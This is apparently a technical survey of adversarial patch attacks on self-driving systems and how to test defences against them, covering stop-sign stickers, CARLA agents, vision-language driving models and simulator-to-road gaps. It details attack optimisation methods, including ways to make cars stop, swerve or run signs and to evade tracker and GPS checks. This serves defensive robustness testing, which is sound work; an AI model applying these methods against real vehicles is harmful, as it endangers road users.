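| Ordinary model, random views combined | 4.2 | 76.8 |
| EAD's perception model, random views | 18.1 | 30.8 |
| The same with the learned policy | 3.1 | 11.3 |
| Full EAD, trained on noise patches | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| REIN-EAD | 2.1 | 7.4 |

Random movement is enough to counter an attacker who optimises for one view, so there is little reason to train a policy for that case. Random movement fails when the attacker plans for a range of views. Learning to combine the views then removes more than half of the attacker's successes, and choosing the views well removes most of the rest. REIN-EAD does no better than EAD here. The test used only 100 pairs of faces, so a difference of one or two percentage points is only one or two pairs.

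REIN-EAD's advantage over EAD is clearer under adaptive attacks. These attacks optimised a patch over random camera movements, tried to corrupt the belief, or tried to make the policy hold the camera still. When the goal was to avoid recognition, the most successful attack worked 22.1% of the time against EAD and 14.4% of the time against REIN-EAD.

An attack that followed the true gradients through the whole system was possible only against EAD, which takes four steps, because REIN-EAD's 16 steps needed too much memory. It succeeded against EAD in 15.8% of cases, compared with 22.1% for the attack that assumed random movements. The EAD paper suggests that the gradients vanished or exploded. The better-informed attacker also did worse in the AdROD tests, so a better optimiser would probably find stronger patches against both systems.

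### A car cannot circle a stop sign

The simulated camera jumps instantly to its next position, but a real car would have to drive there. To change its viewing angle by 60 degrees while staying 20 m from an object, the car would have to move 17 m to the side.

In the stopping-distance example, a detector would normally find the stop sign at 45 m, and the car has to start reacting at 23 m. If the sign stands 3.5 m to the side of the camera's path, the viewing angle changes from 4.4 to 8.7 degrees between those distances. The car takes 1.6 s to cover them, so a camera recording 20 images a second takes about 32 images, all within 4.3 degrees of each other. Moving half a metre within the lane adds about one degree at 30 m. The face attack that defeated random movement covered a far wider range of viewing angles.

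A motorised camera would not help much, because turning a camera on the spot does not show the sign from a different side. Slowing down gives the system more time to look, but the attacker may want to cause an unnecessary slowdown. If the policy could also steer, a patch might influence the steering. The two papers tested adaptive attacks designed to stop the camera from moving, but none designed to send it somewhere harmful.

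Neither paper penalizes movement or tests a complete drive. REIN-EAD takes 11.5 ms per face on a desktop graphics card, so computing time is not the obstacle. The method seems better suited to machines that can stop and look around, such as slow delivery robots.

### What ordinary driving already provides

A patch on a sign has to work at several scales as the car approaches. Some patches fail to do so even when the model has no policy for moving and looking again, but attackers can prepare for the changes in scale. Wong and colleagues, for instance, optimised their patches on images from five to eight drives through the same location. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a road test in which a phone inside a car moving at about 7 km/h filmed a pedestrian. The detector reliably found the person holding blank paper but failed completely when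 they held the printed patch.

Even a large change of viewing angle does not reliably protect a model from an adversarial patch. *AdvScene* reports tests of printed patches on seven real objects, including three road signs. At less than 1 m, the patches' success rate fell from 62.6% within 15 degrees of the original view to 0.2% beyond 45 degrees. Between 1 and 3 m, however, it was 60.7% within 15 degrees and 66.9% beyond 45 degrees. In the rendered tests, optimising the patches over strongly varied geometry made them work from a much wider range of views.

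Several cameras on one car see a distant object from nearly the same angle. For two cameras 1.2 m apart, the angles to a sign 23 m away differ by 3 degrees. Every camera also records a printed pattern, so multiple cameras are more useful against attacks on the cameras themselves, which can affect each one differently. *AD²* (2026) describes a detector that can reveal such differences by checking whether three cameras with overlapping views agree with each other and across two successive moments.

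Combining images over time also fails to stop some attacks. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a 3D detector that merges successive images filtered out older attacks whose effect varied from image to image, but an attack with a consistent effect still worked. *MotionPatch* (2026) adds a loss that suppresses moments when a detector finds a pedestrian again for a few images. Its patches succeeded in 85% of cases against a detector whose weights the attacker knew.

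In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the change in viewing angle to carry out the attack. They optimised a fixed pattern for a vehicle so that its detected 3D box shifts a little further in each of three successive images. The box keeps a credible size and direction, so the tracking software infers that the vehicle is cutting into the lane. The attack led to hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases. The rate on an ordinary road may be lower, because Ju and colleagues added the pattern digitally to recorded drives and selected scenes with a large change of angle. But their result contradicts the assumption that more views will expose a patch, since each new view in this attack supports the false conclusion that the vehicle is cutting in.

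The perception model that combines views is therefore the more useful half of EAD for a car. A developer could train it in CARLA on images from normal approaches, with patches optimised over the whole approach, and leave the driving to the planner. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for robot arms, rechecking suspected patches as the robot's ordinary movements change the scene. On one set of tasks, this raised the success rate under attack from 0% to 70%.

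A developer could test whether an active policy helps on a road by limiting its actions to small changes of speed and position within the lane, then comparing the results with those of the same perception model given the same number of images from a normal approach. The score should include the distance the car has left for braking.

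## Testing the trained model in a full drive

Adversarial training can raise a perception model's scores, but whether the car crashes or misses a stop depends on more than perception. To find out whether the training prevents such events, the developer has to put the model back into the driving agent and let the agent drive. The rest of the agent may correct a perception error before it affects braking, or turn a brief error into a lasting one.

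### Between the detector and the brakes

Many agents pass detections to a tracker, which confirms an object after several detections in a row and drops it after several misses in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists typical settings. For example, Apollo, Baidu's driving software, confirms an object after four detections and drops it after six misses.

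These settings determine how well an attack has to work, so a car can be safe or dangerous with the same detector score. In the stop-sign example, the camera records 36 images while the sticker has to hide the sign. If the sticker hides it in a random 90% of them, an agent that remembers a sign from the first detection will almost certainly stop, because the chance of 36 misses in a row is 2%. An agent that needs four detections in a row will almost certainly drive on, because its chance of getting them is 0.3%. If the sticker hides the sign in only half of the images, the second agent's chance of getting four in a row rises to 71%.

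Other sensors help against some attacks. A laser scanner can measure a parked car that the camera misses, but it cannot read the colour of a traffic light. The car's own motion can weaken or strengthen an attack. A steering error from one image moves the car only a little, but the next image then shows the lane from a slightly wrong position, and the model may correct the error or add to it.

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) connects OpenPilot to a driving simulator and models the last defences against a crash: automatic emergency braking and a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 35 m in that time, so the driver reacts too late if the car fails to detect a sign 23 m away. A tester who includes emergency braking should also run the drives without it, because the braking may prevent crashes and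 so hide the perception model's errors.

### Stop-sign attacks that hid the sign but did not stop the car from stopping

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs make a car run the sign. They chose five combinations of attack and detector, printed the signs at full size, put them at the roadside and filmed the approach from 45 m to 4 m. For each of nine distance ranges, they measured how often the detector found the sign. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates. The rest of the agent consisted of a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers.

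The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of images, averaged over the nine ranges. Yet the car never ran the sign with any of the five combinations, in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h).

The 71.2% is misleading because YOLOv2, the detector in that test, never found even an untouched sign beyond 20 m, so every image from further away counted as a success for the attack. The same calculation using the published detection rates for the untouched sign gives a miss rate of 66.4%, so the attack added less than five percentage points.

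Another attack failed because it was weak at the distance where the car had to start braking. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 m to brake. Between 15 and 20 m, YOLOv3 still detected the attacked sign in 90.4% of images, which was enough for the tracker to keep tracking it.

Wang and colleagues then designed SysAdv, which adapts existing attacks to the whole system. (AdROD's tests used patches of this kind.) The first change concerns the size of the sign in the images used for the optimisation. The sign's width in pixels, $s$, grows as the car gets closer, and at constant speed the camera records each size with a frequency of

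$$p(s)\propto\frac{1}{s^2}$$

so a sign about 20 pixels wide appears four times as often as one about 40 pixels wide. Older attacks sampled all sizes equally and spent much of their effort on close-up views. The second change removes sizes that do not matter, which are those inside the braking distance and those at which the detector would not find the sign anyway.

On average, the car ran the sign in about 70% of runs with both changes, 20% with only the first, and 28% with only the second. For one attack on YOLOv5, the share of images in which the attack hid the sign rose from 41% to 62%, and the share of runs in which the car ran the sign at 35 mph rose from 0% to 100%. At 25 mph, the car ran the sign in only 10% of runs, even after a further adjustment, because a slower car can brake later, at distances where the patch works poorly.

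The zeros for the older attacks may understate the danger, because random deletion ignores that real misses cluster, and clustered misses make a tracker drop an object. The zeros also depend on how hard the car brakes. When it braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², the older attack on YOLOv5 made it run the sign at 35 mph in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open driving system. An existing T-shirt attack on pedestrian detection led to collisions in an average of 47% of runs before adaptation and 82% afterwards. The study gives good reason to distrust per-image scores, but it doesn't show that attacks on detectors are harmless.

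A developer can also sample the training images' distances from the same distribution, so that the model learns most from the stretch of road where a detection still changes the outcome.

### Three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition in which driving agents complete fixed routes. Wong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, attacked three of its open-source agents without changing their code. NEAT outputs waypoints, Rails outputs steering and pedal commands directly, and TCP can output both. They tested the agents on one straight road and one right-hand bend in CARLA's Town 2, where all three made no mistakes when there was no patch.

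To make a patch, Wong and colleagues recorded images at the location, pasted the patch into them in the right perspective, and optimised it against the agent's network. To make an agent that plans with waypoints stop, they minimised the sum of the waypoints' squared distances from the car, which pulls the planned path back towards the bumper. They then loaded the patch into the running simulator through CARLA's texture-streaming interface, and the Leaderboard software scored the drive as usual.

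CARLA's daylight bleached the patch's colours. Wong and colleagues tried to model this, then switched off the lighting for the patch so that it kept its original colours in sun or shade. A printed patch would lose contrast, so the attacks are probably stronger in these tests than they would be under CARLA's normal lighting.

The stopping attack worked on all three agents. For TCP, Wong and colleagues compared drives with no patch, random noise, a patch optimised without colour correction, and a colour-corrected patch. Only the colour-corrected patch stopped the car, and it did so in all three repetitions.

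The steering attacks all failed at first. The patch was meant to send the car into the opposite lane on the straight road and make it miss the turn in the bend. The patches did change the direction of the networks' waypoints, but the steering commands barely changed. TCP and NEAT receive GPS points along their route, and if the network's waypoints point too far away from the next GPS point, the agent steers towards the GPS point instead.

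Wong and colleagues then switched off these rules, and in further drives replaced the network's output with a constant wrong direction:

| Source of the wrong direction | GPS rules | TCP | NEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | On | Stays in lane | Stays in lane |
| Patch | Off | Leaves lane | Stays in lane |
| Constant value | On | Stays in lane | Stays in lane |
| Constant value | Off | Leaves lane | Leaves lane |

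NEAT resisted the patch even without the rules, which Wong and colleagues attribute to its PID controller. The controller does pass on a wrong direction if it is constant, so the patch's effect on NEAT was probably too weak or too brief to get through.

The rules protect against steering attacks but not stopping attacks, because they compare directions and a shortened path still points in the right direction. Their protection also varies by location. Using the Leaderboard's routes, Wong and colleagues calculated that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in Town 2.

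The attacker in these tests knew the network's weights but not the rules. An attacker who also knew the rules could aim for an error just too small to trigger them. At 50 km/h, a heading error of 3 degrees moves the car sideways by 0.7 m per second, so the car could leave its lane within two seconds if nothing corrected the error. Nobody has shown that a patch can hold such a small error steady, but a test of the whole agent should include an attack that tries to do so.

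For adversarial training, the drives with the rules off are the most useful part of the method, because they let the developer tell whether the training or the GPS rule keeps the model in its lane.

### Measuring a drive

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, sort the measures for whole systems into safety, such as the collision rate, functionality, such as the share of the route completed, and etiquette, such as average acceleration. CARLA's driving score combines safety and functionality:

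$$\mathrm{DS}=R\cdot\prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

$R$ is the percentage of the route completed, $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $p_j$ is the penalty factor for that type. According to *AD²*, the factors are 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. An agent that completes 80% of the route, hits one car and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6.

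The collision rate is the share of drives with a collision, but papers count collisions differently. In its open-loop tests, *RiskStage* (2026) records a collision if the car's planned box overlaps another road user's box at any sampled instant. It averages over the starting points within each scene and then over scenes, so long scenes do not count more than short ones. A planned collision may not happen, since the agent may replan.

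Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car at 14 m/s that is 20 m behind another at 4 m/s has a time to collision of 20 / (14 − 4) = 2 seconds. The lowest value during a drive shows how close the car came to crashing, so it can reveal an attack's effect even when no crash occurs. But two cars at the same speed have an infinite time to collision even if they are only 3 m apart, so a tester should record the distance as well.

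The tester should measure the goal in the threat model directly, because no combined score can replace it. For the sticker on the stop sign, this means recording the car's speed at the stop line in every drive and counting the drives in which it is above 20 km/h.

### Blur, interference and ghost objects

The driving score is the main measure in the CARLA tests of *AD²*. Sahu and colleagues attacked two agents that combine cameras with a laser scanner, Transfuser and Interfuser. They left the laser data untouched and changed only the camera images, with blur, coloured strips from radio interference, or faint noise that makes a detector report ghost objects. The attacker had no access to the agents. Each attack hit every image, every fourth or every eleventh, with the camera recording 20 images a second. The table shows the driving scores under blur:

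| Images attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every eleventh | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Every fourth | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Every one | 0.13 | 1.5 |

With every image blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's better results to a safety controller that checks its commands. Even without an attack, this controller made Interfuser drive so cautiously that it ran out of time, so it scored only 74.2.

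Similar scores can come from very different drives. Transfuser scored 0.26 under the strongest radio interference, close to its 0.13 under constant blur. But with the interference it had no infractions, because it got stuck after about 3 m of the 1,130 m route.

The results for the other two attacks are erratic. Faint ghost-object noise lowered Transfuser's score to 23.4 when added to every image, but to 1.1 when added to every fourth. Interfuser scored a perfect 100 in three of the nine settings with radio interference, better than without an attack. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the timing of the disturbance matters. Chance is an equally good explanation, since all results come from one route, apparently with one drive per setting. They also note that a tiny change in one command can alter the rest of the drive, including how the surrounding traffic behaves. The effect of constant blur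 is too large to be due to chance, but the differences between most other settings could be.

The paper's detector, also called AD², labels camera images as clean or as one of the three attacks. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 ms for each. The test used a different route from the training but the same three attacks. A method that had not learned from attack examples recognised blur but could not tell the other two attacks from clean images, so AD² may also miss attacks it was not trained on.

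Sahu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. They argue that such an attacker would need extremely precise sound or radio signals. This is plausible for the attacks that use sound or radio, but not for the ghost objects, which the attacker computes digitally. They also left the question of how the car should respond to an alarm for future work. If the car makes an emergency stop, an attacker who wants to stop it only has to trigger the alarm.

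### Planners in NAVSIM

A generative planner produces or stores many candidate paths, and a part of the network called the scoring head picks the one with the highest score. *Off the Rails*, by Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, reports attacks on four such planners in NAVSIM, one of which chooses among 16,384 stored paths. A small change to the image can make a dangerous path score higher than a safe one, and none of the four planners checks the chosen path afterwards.

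In NAVSIM, the planner receives camera images and outputs one path for the next few seconds. NAVSIM then moves a simulated car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. This is not a closed-loop test, because the planner gets no new images on the way and the other road users don't brake or swerve to avoid the car.

NAVSIM's score, which Geng and colleagues also use, is

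$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\cdot\mathrm{DAC}\cdot\frac{\sum_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m w_m}$$

NC stands for no collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. The scores $s_m$ rate progress, time to collision and comfort, with weights $w_m$. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so smooth driving can't make up for a crash. In closed-loop tests, Geng and colleagues average this score over the drive and multiply the average by the share of the route completed.

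Bouzidi and colleagues first added noise of up to 8 levels to the front camera's image, computed separately for each image. The planners' collision rates rose from between 1% and 11% to between 26% and 51%. A patch on other vehicles, which is closer to a roadside attack, had much less effect. It was a single pattern for all scenes, pasted over half of each vehicle's bounding box. The figures are collision rates in per cent:

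| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3 | 2.2 | 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

The paper's attack success rate is misleading because any drop in the driving score apparently counts as a success. By that measure, even the random patch succeeded in 42 to 55% of cases, compared with 51 to 69% for the optimised patch. The collision rates are more informative, and they show a clear effect on DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Aug but very little on GTRS-DP.

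### Vision-language models in CARLA

Vision-language driving models describe the scene in words and recommend an action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on three of them, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, using patches on a bus shelter and a billboard. At a pedestrian crossing, the patch was meant to make the model recommend accelerating, and on a motorway, turning right into a concrete barrier. The attacker could see only the models' answers and needed about 6,000 queries for each patch.

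The models recommended the attacker's action in 73.5 to 76.0% of images, while 3.8 to 6.3% of baseline recommendations were inappropriate. Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92% of its descriptions without the patch and 21% with it. LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% but often recommended accelerating anyway, so a test that only checks whether the model mentions the pedestrian would miss some dangerous recommendations.

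Fernandez and colleagues call these experiments closed-loop, but they count recommendations in single images and report no collisions or lane departures. They also conclude that requiring the same result in several images would not help, because the attacks succeeded in 6 to 8 images in a row. Unless the car slowed down, one of the figures for the motorway must be wrong. The car drives at 85 km/h, the billboard becomes visible at 80 m, and the test uses one image every half second. At that speed, the car passes the billboard after 3.4 seconds, which is time for seven images, but the average run of successes for LeapVAD is 7.8.

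In a follow-up study, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tried each model's patch on the other two. The patches kept 73 to 91% of their success rate. A developer should therefore include patches from other models in the test, particularly models with the same image encoder, because patches transferred best between those.

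### A test procedure

Each of these studies leaves out something that another includes. A complete test has five conditions. The developer runs both the original and the trained model in every condition, using the same scenes and random seeds.

1. **Clean drives.** These show what the training costs in normal driving. The CARLA drives with MA2T lack them for the defended models.
2. **A random pattern** of the same size, material and position as the attack, as in CARLA-GeAR.
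3. **The known attack**, which is the one from the training, computed again on the trained weights.
4. **An unseen attack.** This should include the attack family and the class of object held back from the training, as well as patterns from other models.
5. **An adaptive attack on the whole defence.** The attacker knows the weights, the training method, the tracker and the control rules, and optimises for the event in the threat model.

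The tester should log the detections, the planner's decisions and the pedal commands for every drive. If a drive under attack ends well, the log shows which part of the agent corrected the error. Repeating some of these drives with the GPS rules and emergency braking off shows how much the model contributed.

Two drives with the same settings can still differ, so the tester needs a way to separate an attack's effect from chance. Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, offer a starting point. They drove NVIDIA's Alpamayo models through 50 reconstructed scenes in AlpaSim and corrupted the text instructions with errors such as typos and scrambled words. The measure at each time step is the excess deviation

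$$\Delta_t=d(o'_t,o^{\text{ref}}_t)-d(o^0_t,o^{\text{ref}}_t)$$

where $o'_t$ is the car's position under attack, $o^0_t$ is its position in a clean drive, $o^{\text{ref}}_t$ is the reference position, and $d$ is the distance between two positions. An attack succeeds if the average of $\Delta_t$ exceeds a threshold over a long enough stretch of the drive. This avoids counting a single noisy moment, but also catches a deviation that an average over the whole drive would dilute. By this measure, the attacks changed the path in 72% of drives with the older model and 48% with the newer one.

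Subtracting the result of one clean drive from that of the attacked drive does not remove random variation, because two clean drives would also differ. A simple check is to repeat the comparison with a second clean drive in place of the attacked one. If 20% of these comparisons count as successes, a 25% success rate for the real attack is only weak evidence that it works.

### Signs that a defence only hides its gradients

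A defence can make attacks fail without making the model more robust. If it rounds the image, adds random noise or saturates the network's outputs, the gradient may become zero or point in a useless direction. The harmful patterns still exist, but projected gradient descent no longer finds them. Several results are typical of this:

- An attack with many small steps does worse than one with a single large step.
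- A pattern computed on a different model works better than one computed on the defended model.
- Random search finds patterns that the gradient attack misses.
- The success rate falls as the budget grows (hardness inversion), or stops rising well short of 100%. With no limit at all, the attacker could paint over the whole sign, so an attack that still fails has not searched properly.
- An attacker who knows more does worse, as in the tests of AdROD and EAD.

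Each of these signs means that the reported attack success rate is too low, though none proves that the defence is worthless. The remedy depends on the cause. If the defence contains a step without a gradient, such as JPEG compression, the attacker can use the straight-through method that Xu and colleagues applied to the renderer. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. If the gradients vanish, a different loss often helps, such as one that uses the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities.

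A whole agent has more places where gradients disappear than a detector alone, because the tracker counts detections, rules either trigger or do not, and the planner switches between states. To work around this, attackers can first use gradients to compute a few hundred patterns that affect the detector in different ways, then let the agent drive past each one and keep those that come closest to the attack's goal. A search without gradients can then refine the best patterns, using a smooth measure such as the agent's speed at the stop line.

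Plain adversarial training adds no such step to the model, so it hides gradients less often than most other defences. It can still hide them. Mądry and colleagues, for example, trained networks that resisted a one-step attack but not PGD.

### How many drives are enough

Suppose the car completes $n$ drives under attack without a failure. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the drives are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

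$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Drives without a failure | Upper limit for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With ten drives in each setting of the stop-sign study, the true failure rate could therefore be as high as 26%. The same formula applies to false alarms. The AD² detector raised none on 1,780 clean samples, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.17%. But with a camera that takes 20 images a second, the detector could still raise a false alarm about every 30 seconds.

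One failure in 300 drives raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%. With five conditions, two models and 300 drives each, the whole test takes 3,000 drives. At 30 seconds per drive, that takes 25 hours on one simulator running in real time, plus the time to compute the attacks.

Most agents will not get through 300 drives without a failure, even when nobody attacks them. Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark, has 220 short routes with one dangerous situation each, and the best agent in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) succeeds on 72% of them. The tester therefore has to check whether an attack raises the failure rate above 28%. Detecting a rise to 33% with 80% probability takes about 1,300 independent drives with the attack and as many without. Using the same scenes and seeds for both usually reduces this number, because much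 of the variation cancels out.

The drives also have to be independent. If a tester drives through each of 30 junctions ten times, and the layout of the junction largely determines whether the attack works, the 300 drives provide little more information than 30 independent drives, and the limit is closer to 9.5% than to 1%.

Even 300 independent drives bound the failure rate only for the kinds of scene the tester sampled and the patterns tested. A stronger optimiser might find a pattern that causes more failures.

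Against an attacker who chooses the scene, the 1% is no bound at all. Let $f(e)$ be the chance that the attack succeeds in scene $e$. The test limits the average of $f$ over the distribution $P$, but the attacker is interested in its maximum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim P}\big[f(e)\big]\le 0.01\quad\text{is compatible with}\quad\max_e f(e)=1$$

In a city with 1,000 junctions, the attack might work every time at ten of them and never at the others. A tester who picks a junction at random for each of 300 drives has a 5% chance of missing all ten. An attacker with a copy of the agent and a simulator can try all 1,000 and put the sticker at one of the ten. Similarly, the GPS rules that protect TCP in 30% of Town 2 do not help if the attacker picks a place in the other 70%.

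The tester therefore has to search for bad scenes as the attacker would, using an optimiser to choose the junction, time of day, approach speed and pattern together. The developer can then add to the training any scene in which the model fails. If the search finds no failures, it still doesn't show how often the model would fail, so the tester should report how many scenes and patterns were tried, which methods were used and how much computing time was available.

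## Measuring the gap between simulator and road

A simulator can mislead a developer about an attack in two ways. It can overstate a threat when a pattern works in the rendered scene but loses its effect once it is printed and filmed from a moving car. The developer may then give up clean performance to defend against something harmless. The simulator can also miss a threat because its renderer or camera model cannot produce the effect that the attack relies on, which leaves the car undefended against that attack.

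To put a number on the gap, let $s$ be the share of drives in which the attack reaches its goal, and $c$ the share in which a random pattern of the same size does. The effect of the attack is $a=s-c$, and the gap is

$$g=a_{\text{sim}}-a_{\text{road}}$$

If the attack succeeds in 70% of simulated drives and 25% of real ones, and the random pattern in 5% of both, the gap is 65 − 20 = 45 percentage points. A negative gap means the threat is larger on the road than in the simulator.

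Patterns optimised in a simulator tend to produce positive gaps, because they are selected for their effect there, including any effect that comes from the renderer's mistakes. Testing printed copies on the road will therefore rarely reveal a threat that the simulator misses. To find such threats, the tester also needs patterns from other sources, such as published attacks on real cars or patterns optimised in front of a real camera.

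### From the file to the network

At 23 m, where the car has to start reacting to the stop sign, each of the four by four squares on the 20 cm sticker covers about 2.2 pixels. On the way from the file to the network, the pattern goes through seven stages:

1. Printing narrows the range of colours. Ink cannot reproduce the brightest greens and blues of a screen, so the printer substitutes the nearest colour it can mix. Black ink also reflects a few per cent of the light, so it is never fully black.
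2. The surface adds reflections. A glossy sticker mixes some of the sky into every square. At night, the sheeting on a real stop sign sends the headlights' light back towards the car, while ordinary paper scatters it, so every colour on a paper sticker looks dark beside the sign.
3. The light changes brightness and hue. Evening sun turns white squares orange, and the shadow of a branch adds edges that were not in the file.
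4. The lens spreads each point over a pixel or more, and a dirty or wet windscreen spreads it further. With squares only 2.2 pixels wide, this already mixes neighbouring colours.
5. The camera sets its exposure for the whole image. If the sky behind the sign is bright, the sign comes out dark. In direct sun, several light squares may all reach the maximum value of 255, which erases the differences between them.
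6. Motion smears the image while the shutter is open.
7. Image processing turns the sensor's readings into a picture. Each sensor cell usually measures only one colour, and the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring cells. It then removes noise, adjusts contrast, sharpens edges and often compresses the result.

For a sign at a sideways distance $X$ and a forward distance $Z$, a camera with focal length $f$ moving at speed $v$ with an exposure time $t$ produces a blur of about

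$$\frac{f\,X\,v\,t}{Z^2}$$

pixels. With $f=1{,}000$, a sign 3.5 m to the side and 23 m ahead, and a speed of 50 km/h, an exposure of 10 ms gives a blur of 0.9 pixels. At dusk, an exposure of 30 ms gives 2.8 pixels, which is more than the width of a square.

Most of these stages weaken a pattern, but sharpening, for example, can restore some of the contrast between squares that the lens removed. CARLA's camera has settings for exposure, lens distortion and motion blur, but they do not reproduce any particular car's image processing. A developer who keeps the default settings trains on patterns that are sharper and cleaner than a real camera would record.

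### How much of a patch survives printing

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) compared digital patches with printed versions of the same patches. They optimised patches for five objects: a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. For the digital test, they pasted each patch into an image of its object. For the physical test, they printed the patch as a sticker on a professional printer costing about $35,000, attached it to the object and photographed it from half a metre away. The table shows the detectors' average confidence that the object was there.

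| Detector and attack | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, DPatch | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN, Robust DPatch | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The digital patches lowered the average confidence by 0.31 and the printed ones by 0.07, so about a quarter of the effect survived.

That average combines very different results for individual objects. With YOLOv3, the printed patch lowered confidence only for the cup, from 0.97 to 0.58. The car stayed at 0.97 and the stop sign at 0.99, while the potted plant rose from 0.81 to 0.87.

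The attacks were also weak before printing. The digital patches left the detector's confidence at 0.76 or higher for the car and 0.82 or higher for the stop sign, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still have found both. Biton and colleagues used the default settings of a public attack library, and a patch optimised for printable colours would probably have kept more of its effect. The figure of a quarter is good evidence that printing matters, but it is not a reliable way to convert other digital results into road results. It also describes only the step from a pasted patch to a printed one. A patch rendered in a simulator has already lost some contrast to shade and distance, so it may lose less when printed.

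Biton and colleagues cite differences between the digital and printed patches as one cause of the gap, reporting that 99.34% of pixels differed. This percentage can exaggerate the difference because it counts pixels that differ by even one brightness level. When they photographed an unchanged scene in the laboratory every 30 seconds, 78% of pixels differed between successive images. The largest difference is more informative, averaging 221 of 255 levels between file and print and 75 between successive photographs.

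The researchers then optimised patches directly on the physical object. A projector casts the current patch onto the object, a camera photographs it, software updates the patch, and the cycle repeats. In one example, a detector's confidence in a cup was 1.0 without a patch, 0.4 with a digital patch and 1.0 with the printed version of that patch. The detector no longer detected the cup when they optimised the patch with the projector. They also demonstrated the method outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign.

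A projector can produce brighter colours than ink, so part of the improvement may come from the medium. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on the gap for protection, because if a simulated pattern loses its effect on the road, an attacker can use a real camera to find one that works there.

### Photographs and reconstructed sites

*REAP*, a 2023 benchmark, was an early large-scale attempt to make digital tests more realistic. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues took 14,651 traffic signs from real street photographs and worked out the perspective and lighting of each. Their software uses both to place a digital patch on the sign.

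Researchers checked the realism of rendered patches by photographing 11 signs in four settings, each with and without a printed patch, and comparing the 44 printed patches with rendered ones. A full perspective model placed the patch's corners about a third more accurately than one that only moved and scaled the patch. For lighting, their best formula multiplies every pixel of the patch by one number and adds another. Its typical error was 0.11, or about 28 of 255 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is more than three times the 8 levels that Xu and colleagues allowed for their faint patches, so the formula is probably too coarse to test them.

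Existing attacks failed on most of the photographs, although attacks on simpler benchmarks often succeed nearly every time. Success on synthetic versions of the signs also correlated poorly with success on the photographs. Lighting and patch position had the largest influence. The patches in this main test were digital, so the results show how far simple simulations overstate an attack relative to a better simulation, rather than relative to the road.

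*AdvScene* (2026) comes closer to a direct measurement. Yuan and Zhang reconstructed seven real scenes with Gaussian splatting and optimised a patch for the main object in each. They embedded the patch in the reconstruction and attached a printed copy to the real object. For each photograph of the printed patch, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstruction from there. For comparison, they also pasted the patch into the rendered image with the correct perspective. The figures are percentage success rates against an image classifier.

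| Distance and viewing angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | Patch in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, beyond 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 to 3 m, within 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| Over 3 m, within 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
| Over 3 m, 15° to 45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |
| All images | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

Pasting predicted a serious threat from close up and to the side, where the printed patch almost never worked, and underestimated the threat beyond 3 m. The reconstruction was much more accurate overall, and Yuan and Zhang describe its success rate as 99.3% consistent with that of the printed patch.

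The rows beyond 3 m matter most for driving, and in those rows the reconstruction overstated the success rate by 15 to 17 points. Yuan and Zhang suspect that errors in the reconstruction and in the camera's position affect the results more when the object covers few pixels. They therefore draw their main conclusions from shorter distances. A stop sign at 23 m is far outside the range where their method has proved accurate.

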